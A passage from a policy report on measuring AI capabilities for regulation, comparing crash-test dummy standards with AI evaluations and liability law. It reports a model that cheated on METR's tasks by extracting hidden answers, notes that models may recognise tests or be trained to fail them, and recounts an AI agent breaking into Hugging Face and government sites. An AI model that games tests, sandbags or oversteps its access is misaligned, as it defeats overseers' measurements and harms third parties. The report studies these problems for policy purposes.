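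NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available. It promised not to penalize a carmaker whose own tests showed compliance when the agency's did not, if the agency concluded that differences between dummies explained the conflicting results. Peck called this assurance "illusory" because it left the outcome to the agency's judgment. The court told NHTSA to specify a proper dummy and then give carmakers a reasonable time before passive protection became compulsory.

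Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", so NHTSA could set the injury limits first and leave the test device for later. He warned that the majority was postponing a promising safety device indefinitely.

### A better dummy, but no airbags

NHTSA published a much more detailed specification for a dummy called Hybrid II in August 1973, eight months after the ruling. It included about 250 drawings and specifications, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. Part 572*. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists 1973 drawings for the head, the neck, and the shoulders and chest, which the court had criticized.

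The agency also developed a routine for approving new dummies, which its engineers Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly describe in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*. Testers repeat the same impact on one dummy and then on several, and calculate how much the readings vary. They rate a standard deviation of up to 5% of the average as excellent and one of more than 10% as unacceptable. The engineers warn that a dummy can look more consistent than it is. If its ribs can move only 50 millimeters, every impact strong enough to push them that far will give a reading of 50.

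This is fairly good evidence that a mandate can force people to improve a measurement. The old specification dated from 1968 and stayed loose while the dummy was only a research tool. Once the legality of every new car depended on the dummy, carmakers had a reason to find its faults, and General Motors sent NHTSA a list of proposed corrections before the court ruled. NHTSA was already paying for research on dummies, so the ruling probably sped up work that was already under way.

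Fixing the measurement problem with a better dummy took eight months, but political disputes kept the mandate from returning for several years. As Wright (1979) explains in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, Congress restricted NHTSA's power over restraints in 1974, after the public rebelled against cars that would not start until people buckled up. In 1976 the transportation secretary chose a demonstration program instead of a rule. His successor ordered passive protection the next year, starting with model year 1982.

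### What a pass-or-fail test needs

The Chrysler ruling and NHTSA's later practice suggest five requirements for a test that decides whether a company may sell a product:

- **A specified procedure.** Two competent laboratories should know exactly what to do and how to score the result.
- **Repeatable results.** The same product should get nearly the same score each time.
- **A shown link to real harm.** The court did not decide whether the dummy predicted human injuries, but NHTSA compares its dummies with data from human bodies.
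- **A justified threshold.** The regulator needs a reason for setting the limit where it does.
- **Resistance to gaming.** A company should not be able to improve its score without making the product safer.

Peck was interpreting two words in a car-safety law, and Congress could write a looser standard for AI. But a company that has lost the right to sell its main product would probably raise the same objections under any statute.

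### One model with three scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. To do this, METR has the model attempt more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

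| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 50 hours but did not say how to score cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol could be legal or illegal depending on how the tester scored it. The dummy's neck caused the same problem. A regulator could specify the scoring rule, but it would also have to specify the prompts and task wording, which METR thinks affect how often a model cheats. Even then, the result might mean little, because METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

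METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable expert judgment, but Peck's definition excludes such judgments from a compliance test.

### Mistakes in the test itself

A test can follow a fixed procedure and still mark correct answers wrong. In 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that experts had checked one by one. Developers widely used it to show their models' progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. The company found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. Every frontier model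 it examined could also reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, apparently from having seen them in training.

The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, while a panel of software engineers found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its figure is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

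Frontier models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

These benchmarks measure how useful a model is for programming, and nobody is proposing them as legal limits on danger. But OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after about eighteen months, even though it had built the benchmark with expert help and the whole industry was using it. If Congress had written that benchmark into a statute in 2024, regulators would still be enforcing it. A secret government test would have far fewer people looking for its mistakes.

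### How many runs are enough?

UK AISI tests hacking ability on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

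Suppose a law banned any model that could take over this network more than half the time. Ten runs are too few to show whether either version would comply, even though the earlier one seems to pass, with 3 successes, and the newer one seems to fail, with 6. A Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with an observed one. At the 95% level, the interval is about 11–60% for the earlier version and about 31–83% for the newer one, so both include 50%. With ten runs, the interval would exclude 50% only if a model succeeded at least nine times or at most once.

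The results from this network alone don't establish that the newer version is better. If the two were equally capable, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. AISI had more evidence, because the newer version also completed a second network that the earlier one had not.

The number of runs needed, *n*, depends on the distance *d* between the observed success rate and the 50% limit. The Wilson interval excludes 50% when:

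*n* > (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ *d*)²

| Observed success rate | Runs needed to exclude 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% or 70% | About 25 |
| 40% or 60% | About 97 |
| 45% or 55% | About 385 |

A hundred runs are feasible. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per attempt, so a hundred attempts could use 10 billion, which is expensive. But evaluators can run many copies at once, and unlike a crash test, a run doesn't destroy a car. Repeatability is probably the easiest of the five requirements for AI testing to meet, at least for a model that isn't very close to the limit.

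The law would also have to specify the token budget, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Their scores are consistent but no longer show how strong the models are. This would matter less if the legal limit were well below the test's ceiling, since a model scoring near the ceiling would clearly exceed it.

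### From a test score to real harm

More runs would only give a more precise measure of how well a model attacks one network, The Last Ones, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The 50% limit is also arbitrary. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at an 11% success rate, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about two-thirds. A real defender might notice the first attempt and block the rest, so the right limit depends on conditions the test doesn't include.

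The evidence is better in biology, where researchers have run a large randomized trial in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters turned off, while the other had only the internet.

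Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. It also did better at growing cells, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

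Leading models were already outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks at the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a novice in a laboratory. The trial does not show that current models are harmless, because it used models from mid-2025 and those of late 2026 are much stronger.

Regulators could not use such a trial to decide whether each new model may go on sale. The trial took eight weeks, while the June 2026 executive order allows 30 days of access. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. But occasional trials could show what scores on cheaper tests mean in practice, much as data from human bodies help NHTSA judge its crash-test dummies.

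### Published tests and secret tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. It had found that some models were copying answers from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This kind of cheating raises scores, whereas a legal limit on dangerous abilities would give developers an incentive to lower them. A company could train a model to fail the known test tasks without removing the underlying ability. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

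Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also makes it harder for a company to check the government's result. NHTSA requires the drawings of its official crash-test dummies to be free for anyone to use, so a carmaker can repeat the test. A developer, however, cannot repeat the classified benchmark in the June order. That matters little while the order compels nothing, but a binding limit based on the benchmark would not meet Peck's definition. As a compromise, the government could publish the procedure and some sample tasks, keep the remaining tasks secret, and let an independent laboratory rerun them if a developer disputes the result.

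### Work on better tests

AISI is building tougher simulated networks with active defenses, which should make the scores better reflect how models would perform in real attacks. OpenAI wants experienced programmers to write new problems specifically for testing, and notes that AI models now make it easier to find faulty tasks. The company has a commercial interest in how the industry measures its products, but its audits are useful because they describe the methods and errors in detail.

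The US institute publishes so little that its part in this work is hard to judge. Its joint tests with UK AISI could check reproducibility if the two institutes ran the same procedure separately before comparing results. NIST is well suited to organize this.

AI evaluators also have to measure capabilities that change quickly, a problem that designers of crash-test dummies did not have. The human body stays the same, yet NHTSA was still revising the chest jacket of one dummy in January 2025 to keep different manufacturers' versions alike, according to its *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5TH Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference*. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. At the faster rate, a regulator that took two years to adopt a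 test would face models able to complete tasks more than 30 times as long as when it started. A statute should therefore specify what a test must show and leave the choice of tasks to a regulator that can change them quickly.

### Duties that need less precision

The Chrysler ruling struck down only the paragraph that specified the dummy. The parts of the rule that did not depend on it stayed in force, including a requirement to fit seat belts. An AI law could likewise impose the duties that testers are ready for and leave the rest until later. The bills before Congress choose different combinations:

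| Duty | What the law has to settle | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Give testers access | Which models, what the developer hands over and when | Yes |
| Run tests and report the results | Which dangers to test for and how to describe the method | Mostly |
| Follow a documented process | What the process must cover and who checks it | Partly |
| Pass a threshold | All five requirements for a pass-or-fail test | No |

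Even without agreement about scores, a law could require developers to give testers much the same access that OpenAI gave METR: the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post. METR says these teams changed none of its conclusions, but it cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could give testers the right to publish without the developer's approval.

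METR's three figures would be useless as a pass mark, but they make a good report because readers can see how each scoring rule affects the result. A reporting duty could require developers to state which version they tested, how many runs they made, how many tokens they allowed and how they treated cheating.

To enforce a process duty, the law could require a developer to write down in advance which test results would delay a release, and have an auditor check that the developer followed those rules. The auditor would not have to decide whether the limits were right. This is also the weakness of a process duty, since a company could comply fully by following a very lenient process.

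### The case for waiting

People who want to wait for better science have good reasons. A model that passes a bad official test may get more trust than it would have had with no test. If a court throws out a premature standard, the regulator can also lose its political opportunity, as NHTSA did after 1972. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and compliance paperwork takes time they could spend improving the tests.

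The usual reply to the objection that evaluations are too imprecise is that only a duty to pass them needs a settled threshold. Governments can already require developers to give testers access, publish results and follow their own release processes. This answers most of the objection, although reporting would also take up evaluators' time. But it leaves a serious gap, because a developer with a weak process could meet all three duties and still release a model with alarming results.

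Before anyone agrees on a number, Congress could close the gap by letting an official block a release based on the evidence as a whole. Drug approval works this way. The 1962 drug law set no passing score, and the FDA still judges each application. For AI, the official could rely on the kind of expert judgment METR made about GPT-5.6 Sol. This would give the government much more discretion than Peck would have allowed NHTSA. The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 shows the danger when outsiders can't tell what evidence an official used.

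Waiting also reduces the pressure to improve the tests. The dummy's specification stayed loose for years, until carmakers stood to lose from it. A duty to publish results would create some of that pressure with a much lighter burden than a pass mark, because a developer whose model looked dangerous would have a strong reason to look for faults in the test.

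## California's SB 813 and other rewards for voluntary testing

A government that can't yet require tests can reward developers who volunteer for them. The best-known reward is a safe harbor, legal protection for a party that meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. The first AI version of California's SB 813, in 2025, proposed one. Legislators had removed almost all of the protection by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it anyway.

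### What the signed laws do

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). It does not require any developer to take a test or hire an auditor. Under the signed text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess an AI model's risks, employs people with enough expertise and stays free of control by the companies it assesses. A developer may pay its IVO market rates but can't make the payment depend on the result.

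The act's reward for developers is a single sentence, which says that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) tells companies that an audit can help reduce their liability. That is true, but juries could already hear evidence that a company had followed good industry practice. An audit can also hurt the company, since a report of a flaw it never fixed would help the person suing. It is also unclear which standards count, because the act only has working groups help the agency identify them.

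The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with California law without joining a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or assigning someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list any deficiencies and any gaps in the access they got. Auditors must keep the evidence for ten years, and the state can remove those that break the rules from the registry. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The signed version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit.

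The agency estimated that the 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The upper estimate equals what Congress appropriated for the whole US institute in 2026.

On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators inside their companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

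### How the liability shield disappeared

The bill's reward shrank in stages:

- **March 2025:** Private bodies chosen by the attorney general could certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.
- **April 2025:** The author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care.
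- **January 2026:** The official summary of a new version listed no liability protection. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records.
- **July 2026:** The author accepted the clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive.

The original defense would have protected both the developer of a certified product and everyone who used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from that company or the software's developer. Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, argued that courts could already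 give a company credit for following a good standard. The signed clause comes close to that position.

Removing the shield changed who opposed the bill. In 2025 the opponents included trial lawyers, child-safety advocates and consumer groups. By July 2026 only business groups were still listed as opponents in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet feared a patchwork of state standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission then in the bill could master every industry that uses AI. Legislators later dropped the commission, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still described it as part of the law.

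The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification and told the Senate committee that it was one of the few bodies qualified to certify AI. It therefore stood to gain from the bill. Safety and privacy groups supported SB 813 because California had no reliable way to tell who was competent to test an AI system. OpenAI presented its support as a way to strengthen AI safety in the states until Congress acts (Lehane, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI gave up little by offering this support, because neither law requires a developer to do anything.

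### What each protection does to a negligence claim

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Suppose criminals use a certified AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $80 million. Suppose also that the hospital can prove that the developer carelessly ignored a warning about its safeguards, and that this made the attack possible.

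| Protection | What the developer has to show | What the hospital recovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $80 million |
| Immunity | That the law covers this kind of claim | Nothing |
| Affirmative defense | That the model was certified at the time | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | That the model was certified at the time | $80 million, if the ignored warning overcomes the presumption |
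| $20 million cap on damages | That the cap applies | $20 million |
| Signed SB 813 | That a suitable audit took place | $80 million, unless the audit persuades the jury that the developer was careful |

Immunity and an affirmative defense can have the same result. The main difference is that a defendant has to raise and prove an affirmative defense, whereas immunity may end the case at the start.

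The presumption is weaker than it sounds, because the hospital has to prove carelessness even without it. Under the April 2025 amendment, any admissible evidence that the court found to contradict the presumption could overcome it. A presumption would help developers much more if the law required unusually strong evidence to defeat it. A cap on damages lets the jury decide who was at fault, but victims' uncompensated losses would be largest after the worst disasters, which AI testing is most meant to prevent.

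### When a developer would volunteer

Whether a developer accepts the offer depends on what the protection is worth. In another example with invented numbers, a developer faces a 2% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $10 million. A defense that halves this cost is worth $5 million. If testing costs $3 million, the developer gains $2 million by joining. If testing also delays a release and that costs another $4 million, the total rises to $7 million and the developer stays out.

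In general, a company that cares only about expected cost joins when:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance of a judgment, *L* its size, *r* the share of the expected cost that the protection removes, *C* the cost of testing and *D* the cost of delay. With the delay, the protection would have to remove more than 70% of the developer's expected cost. A faster test might therefore attract more volunteers than stronger protection would.

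The reward also appeals most to the riskiest companies. A developer with a 6% chance of the same judgment would value the defense at $15 million and join despite the delay, while one with a 0.5% chance would value it at $1.25 million and stay out even without a delay. Attracting risky companies is useful if the test catches dangerous products, but harmful if the test is easy to pass. A startup with $50 million to lose would also stay out, since it could not pay most of the judgment anyway.

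The developer's defense shifts half of the $10 million expected cost to the people who would have won the lawsuits. If the judgment reflects the full harm, a $3 million test saves society money only if it lowers the chance of that harm from 2% to below 1.4%. With the delay included, the chance has to fall below 0.6%.

How much liability developers face is very uncertain. A court might blame only the hackers for the attack on the hospital, leaving the developer with little liability for a safe harbor to remove. Legislators who want to offer liability protection as a reward therefore first need liability law to pose a real threat to developers.

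### What earlier safe harbors achieved

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, when makers of security products feared ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop a terrorist attack. A company can submit its product or service to the Department of Homeland Security for review. The lower level of approval caps the company's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. At the higher level, courts also presume that the company can use the defense available to government contractors, and a victim can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

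Many companies have wanted this protection. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, from explosives detectors to the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. But the protection applies only after the secretary of homeland security finds that an act of terrorism has occurred, and no secretary is well known to have done so. MGM Resorts tried to use the act after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, citing its security contractor's approval. It sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018 to block their claims, then settled in 2019 for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied. The act shows that companies will submit to a government review in exchange for liability protection, but there is little evidence that the reviews have saved lives.

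Ohio's 2018 law gives businesses an affirmative defense when someone sues them for failing to prevent a data breach. To qualify, a business needs a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, and must update the program within a year of a change to the framework. Nobody certifies the program in advance, so a company learns whether it qualifies only after someone sues, and it is hard to count how many companies use the law. Other states, including Utah, have copied the idea. Courts seem to have had few chances to apply the Ohio defense, and there is no good evidence yet that the law reduced breaches.

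The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make while using AI tools for clients. Developers would have to publish information about their models' design, abilities and limits, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Companies that sell AI to hospitals and law firms would probably be the main users. Because the act is still a bill, there is no evidence of its effects. It would reward disclosure without requiring an independent test.

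An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further by limiting developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech News Day's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This is a poor trade for the public, because developers could write the reports themselves and the protection would cover the harms where an outside check matters most.

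### Contracts and threat information

Rewards outside liability law don't take compensation away from victims. A government could prefer tested models when it buys AI, or accept one test in place of many agency reviews. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, takes the second approach by letting agencies reuse the evidence from a service's earlier approval. FedRAMP approval has often taken a year or more, so an AI version would have to be much faster. Government purchasing also has little influence on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere, as Anthropic's defense contract showed.

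Access to classified information might matter more to the largest developers. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model or how they plan to misuse it, and a developer can't buy that knowledge. The Defense Department already shares cyber threat information, some of it classified, with contractors that join a voluntary program. A testing program could offer similar briefings to developers whose staff have security clearances.

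The government could hardly withhold an urgent warning from a developer that declined testing, because the public would also suffer if thieves stole its model. The reward should therefore be something less urgent, such as regular briefings or help securing the company's systems.

Verified companies could also advertise their verification. Fathom (2026) describes a "trusted seal of approval" as part of its model, but California's agency must state that it does not endorse any AI system. Another possible reward is an easier way to comply with existing law, which the EU's code of practice offers. Federal preemption of state laws would be a far larger reward, but only Congress can offer it.

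### Strong protection for weak tests

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned in 2025 that private certifiers would lower their standards to win customers. SB 813 as signed bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor after a harsh audit. Even an honest auditor may use a bad test, as OpenAI's experience with coding benchmarks shows.

Supporters of safe harbors have three good replies, though each is incomplete:

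- **Expiry dates:** Under the first draft of SB 813, a certifier's approval lasted three years. Models' hacking abilities grow so quickly that protection for a model should probably end within months, and whenever the developer makes a major update.
- **Protection only for tested risks:** A model that passed a hacking test would get no protection if it encouraged a user to commit suicide. This removes the worst overreach of the 2025 draft, but lawyers would still argue over where one risk ends and another begins.
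- **Loss of protection for concealment:** A developer that hid a known flaw from its auditor would lose the defense. AB 1405 makes this easier to enforce, because auditors have to record gaps in their access and keep the evidence for ten years.

None of these helps when a developer honestly passes a test that misses the danger. The strength of the protection should match the quality of the test. Current AI evaluations may justify a clause like the one in SB 813, or a presumption that a victim can easily overcome, but they don't justify immunity.

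### Would protected companies resist a mandate?

A company that gets protection by volunteering would lose it if the legislature replaced the voluntary program with a mandate that offered none. So far, though, the leading AI developers have supported both kinds of law. A month after OpenAI backed the Illinois liability bill, the state's legislature passed an audit mandate that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. In September, OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and called for mandatory national rules in the same statement. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of these developers yet has a valuable AI safe harbor to defend. The SAFETY Act has stayed voluntary for more than twenty years, but there has been little demand to make its reviews compulsory.

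An end date for the whole program would help lead to mandatory testing, since companies would have to ask legislators to renew their protection and legislators could demand a mandate in return. Auditors also have different interests from developers. A mandate would bring auditors more customers, so a successful voluntary program creates at least one industry with a reason to lobby for one.

California offers some evidence that voluntary audits can prepare the way for mandatory ones. Legislators removed audit requirements from several earlier AI bills, including the 2025 law on frontier models. Trade groups opposing AB 1405 argued in a letter that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. The two new laws begin to establish both the industry and its standards. On September 10, the day after signing them, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety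 audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The voluntary framework did not stop that mandate, though harm to children creates much stronger political pressure than most AI risks.

### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois's SB 315, which passed the legislature in May 2026, is mandatory for large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. State officials can see the full audit report, and the company must publish a summary.

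This avoids the problem of companies staying out because the reward is too small. Every developer above the revenue threshold has to take part, including the riskiest, and victims keep their full right to sue. But the audit only checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, even if that plan is lenient.

Illinois also asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. California is trying to establish which auditors are competent before it requires frontier developers to hire one. Illinois imposed the requirement first and gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Under the original deadlines, California's registry would open a year after the Illinois audits begin.

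## Congress in 2026: from codifying the institute to requiring tests

When Illinois legislators voted for compulsory audits in May 2026, no federal law required anyone to test or audit a frontier model. The main Senate bill on the subject would only have made the US institute permanent. By November, several members of Congress wanted developers to hand over their models before release. This order fits the incremental argument, except that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing in September 2025.

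None of these bills had become law by December 4, 2026, but their clauses and dates suggest what legislators were reacting to and how much power they would trust the institute with.

### What the codifying bills allow

Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) on February 26. The bill would codify the institute, authorize voluntary standards and have NIST develop methods for simulated attacks on AI systems, MeriTalk reports. It would also order a review of federal rules that may hold back innovation. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law, and the new one had apparently not advanced by December.

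The House counterpart, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), passed committee unanimously in June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the institute no power to compel developers, who would sign voluntary agreements. The text "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

A less conspicuous clause could do more to obstruct a mandate. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gives the institute. If a voluntary test revealed that a model could escape its controls, an official who wanted to suspend the model would need other evidence, or would have to argue that the clause covers only what the company handed over, not the institute's own results. The company would surely dispute that, since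 the institute could not have got those results without the model.

Such a clause makes sense because companies share more when they don't expect the evidence to be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes a similar protection for data on cyber threats, but it allows the data to inform new security regulations. H.R. 9363 has no such exception. The institute's staff could still apply their general experience to a later mandate, but regulators might be unable to act on the specific dangers the staff had found.

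Other clauses would help the institute grow. The commerce secretary could study whether to make it a separate agency and what further authority it needs. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and the secretary could hire up to 15 specialists at salaries as high as the vice president's. Publication would be optional, though, and the section would expire after five years, so it would not make the institute permanent.

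The bill authorizes $20 million a year, about a quarter of what Britain spends on UK AISI. Jay Obernolte, its sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the limit on specialists, because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The bill had apparently not reached the House floor by December 4.

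### The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would codify the institute with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The institute's guidelines would stay voluntary. The mandatory provisions, including those on licensed auditors, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

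The two representatives then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Crowell & Moring dates it to June, probably by confusing it with the draft. The legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives July 23, which fits the July 22 date printed on the text. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it by the time of release, and must tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
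2. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Each year it must hire an auditor to check that it follows the plan.
3. At $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, the developer must also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The verifier reports at least every six months.
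4. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model.

The third duty goes further than the Illinois audit, because the verifier can criticize a plan for being too lenient as well as a developer for breaking it. But under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model worth $200 billion to society would pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. No current evaluation could estimate the benefits or the risk with any confidence. The bill penalizes a developer that denies the verifier access or fails to answer its report, but not one that ignores the verifier's advice.

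The commerce secretary's emergency power is much stronger. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and a final one lasting up to 90, which the secretary can renew only with a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Such a law would have made it harder for Commerce to suspend the two Claude models, though Commerce might have argued that it was acting on the ground of foreign access rather than catastrophic risk.

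The summary does not give the institute a role in any section, and only a clause on evidence involves government testing. If the secretary has published methods relevant to the danger, the department must apply them before making its finding. The institute could write those methods. But if the secretary has published none, the department can make its finding without a technical assessment, so an administration that wanted full discretion would have a reason not to publish any.

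The private assessments would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first verifier with capacity got its license. Even if everyone met the deadlines, the first report might arrive two years after the law passed.

### The summer's incidents as a policy window

In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of the agent's hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies and tried to get into an Australian government site, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. On September 28, the company canceled the release of its newest model because the model had failed internal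 safety tests. By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all asked for more government oversight.

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). His remark summarizes Kingdon's theory of policy windows, which fits the timing of some bills better than others. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although they had published most of its ideas in June. The breach may have helped the bill's prospects, but it cannot explain why they wrote it.

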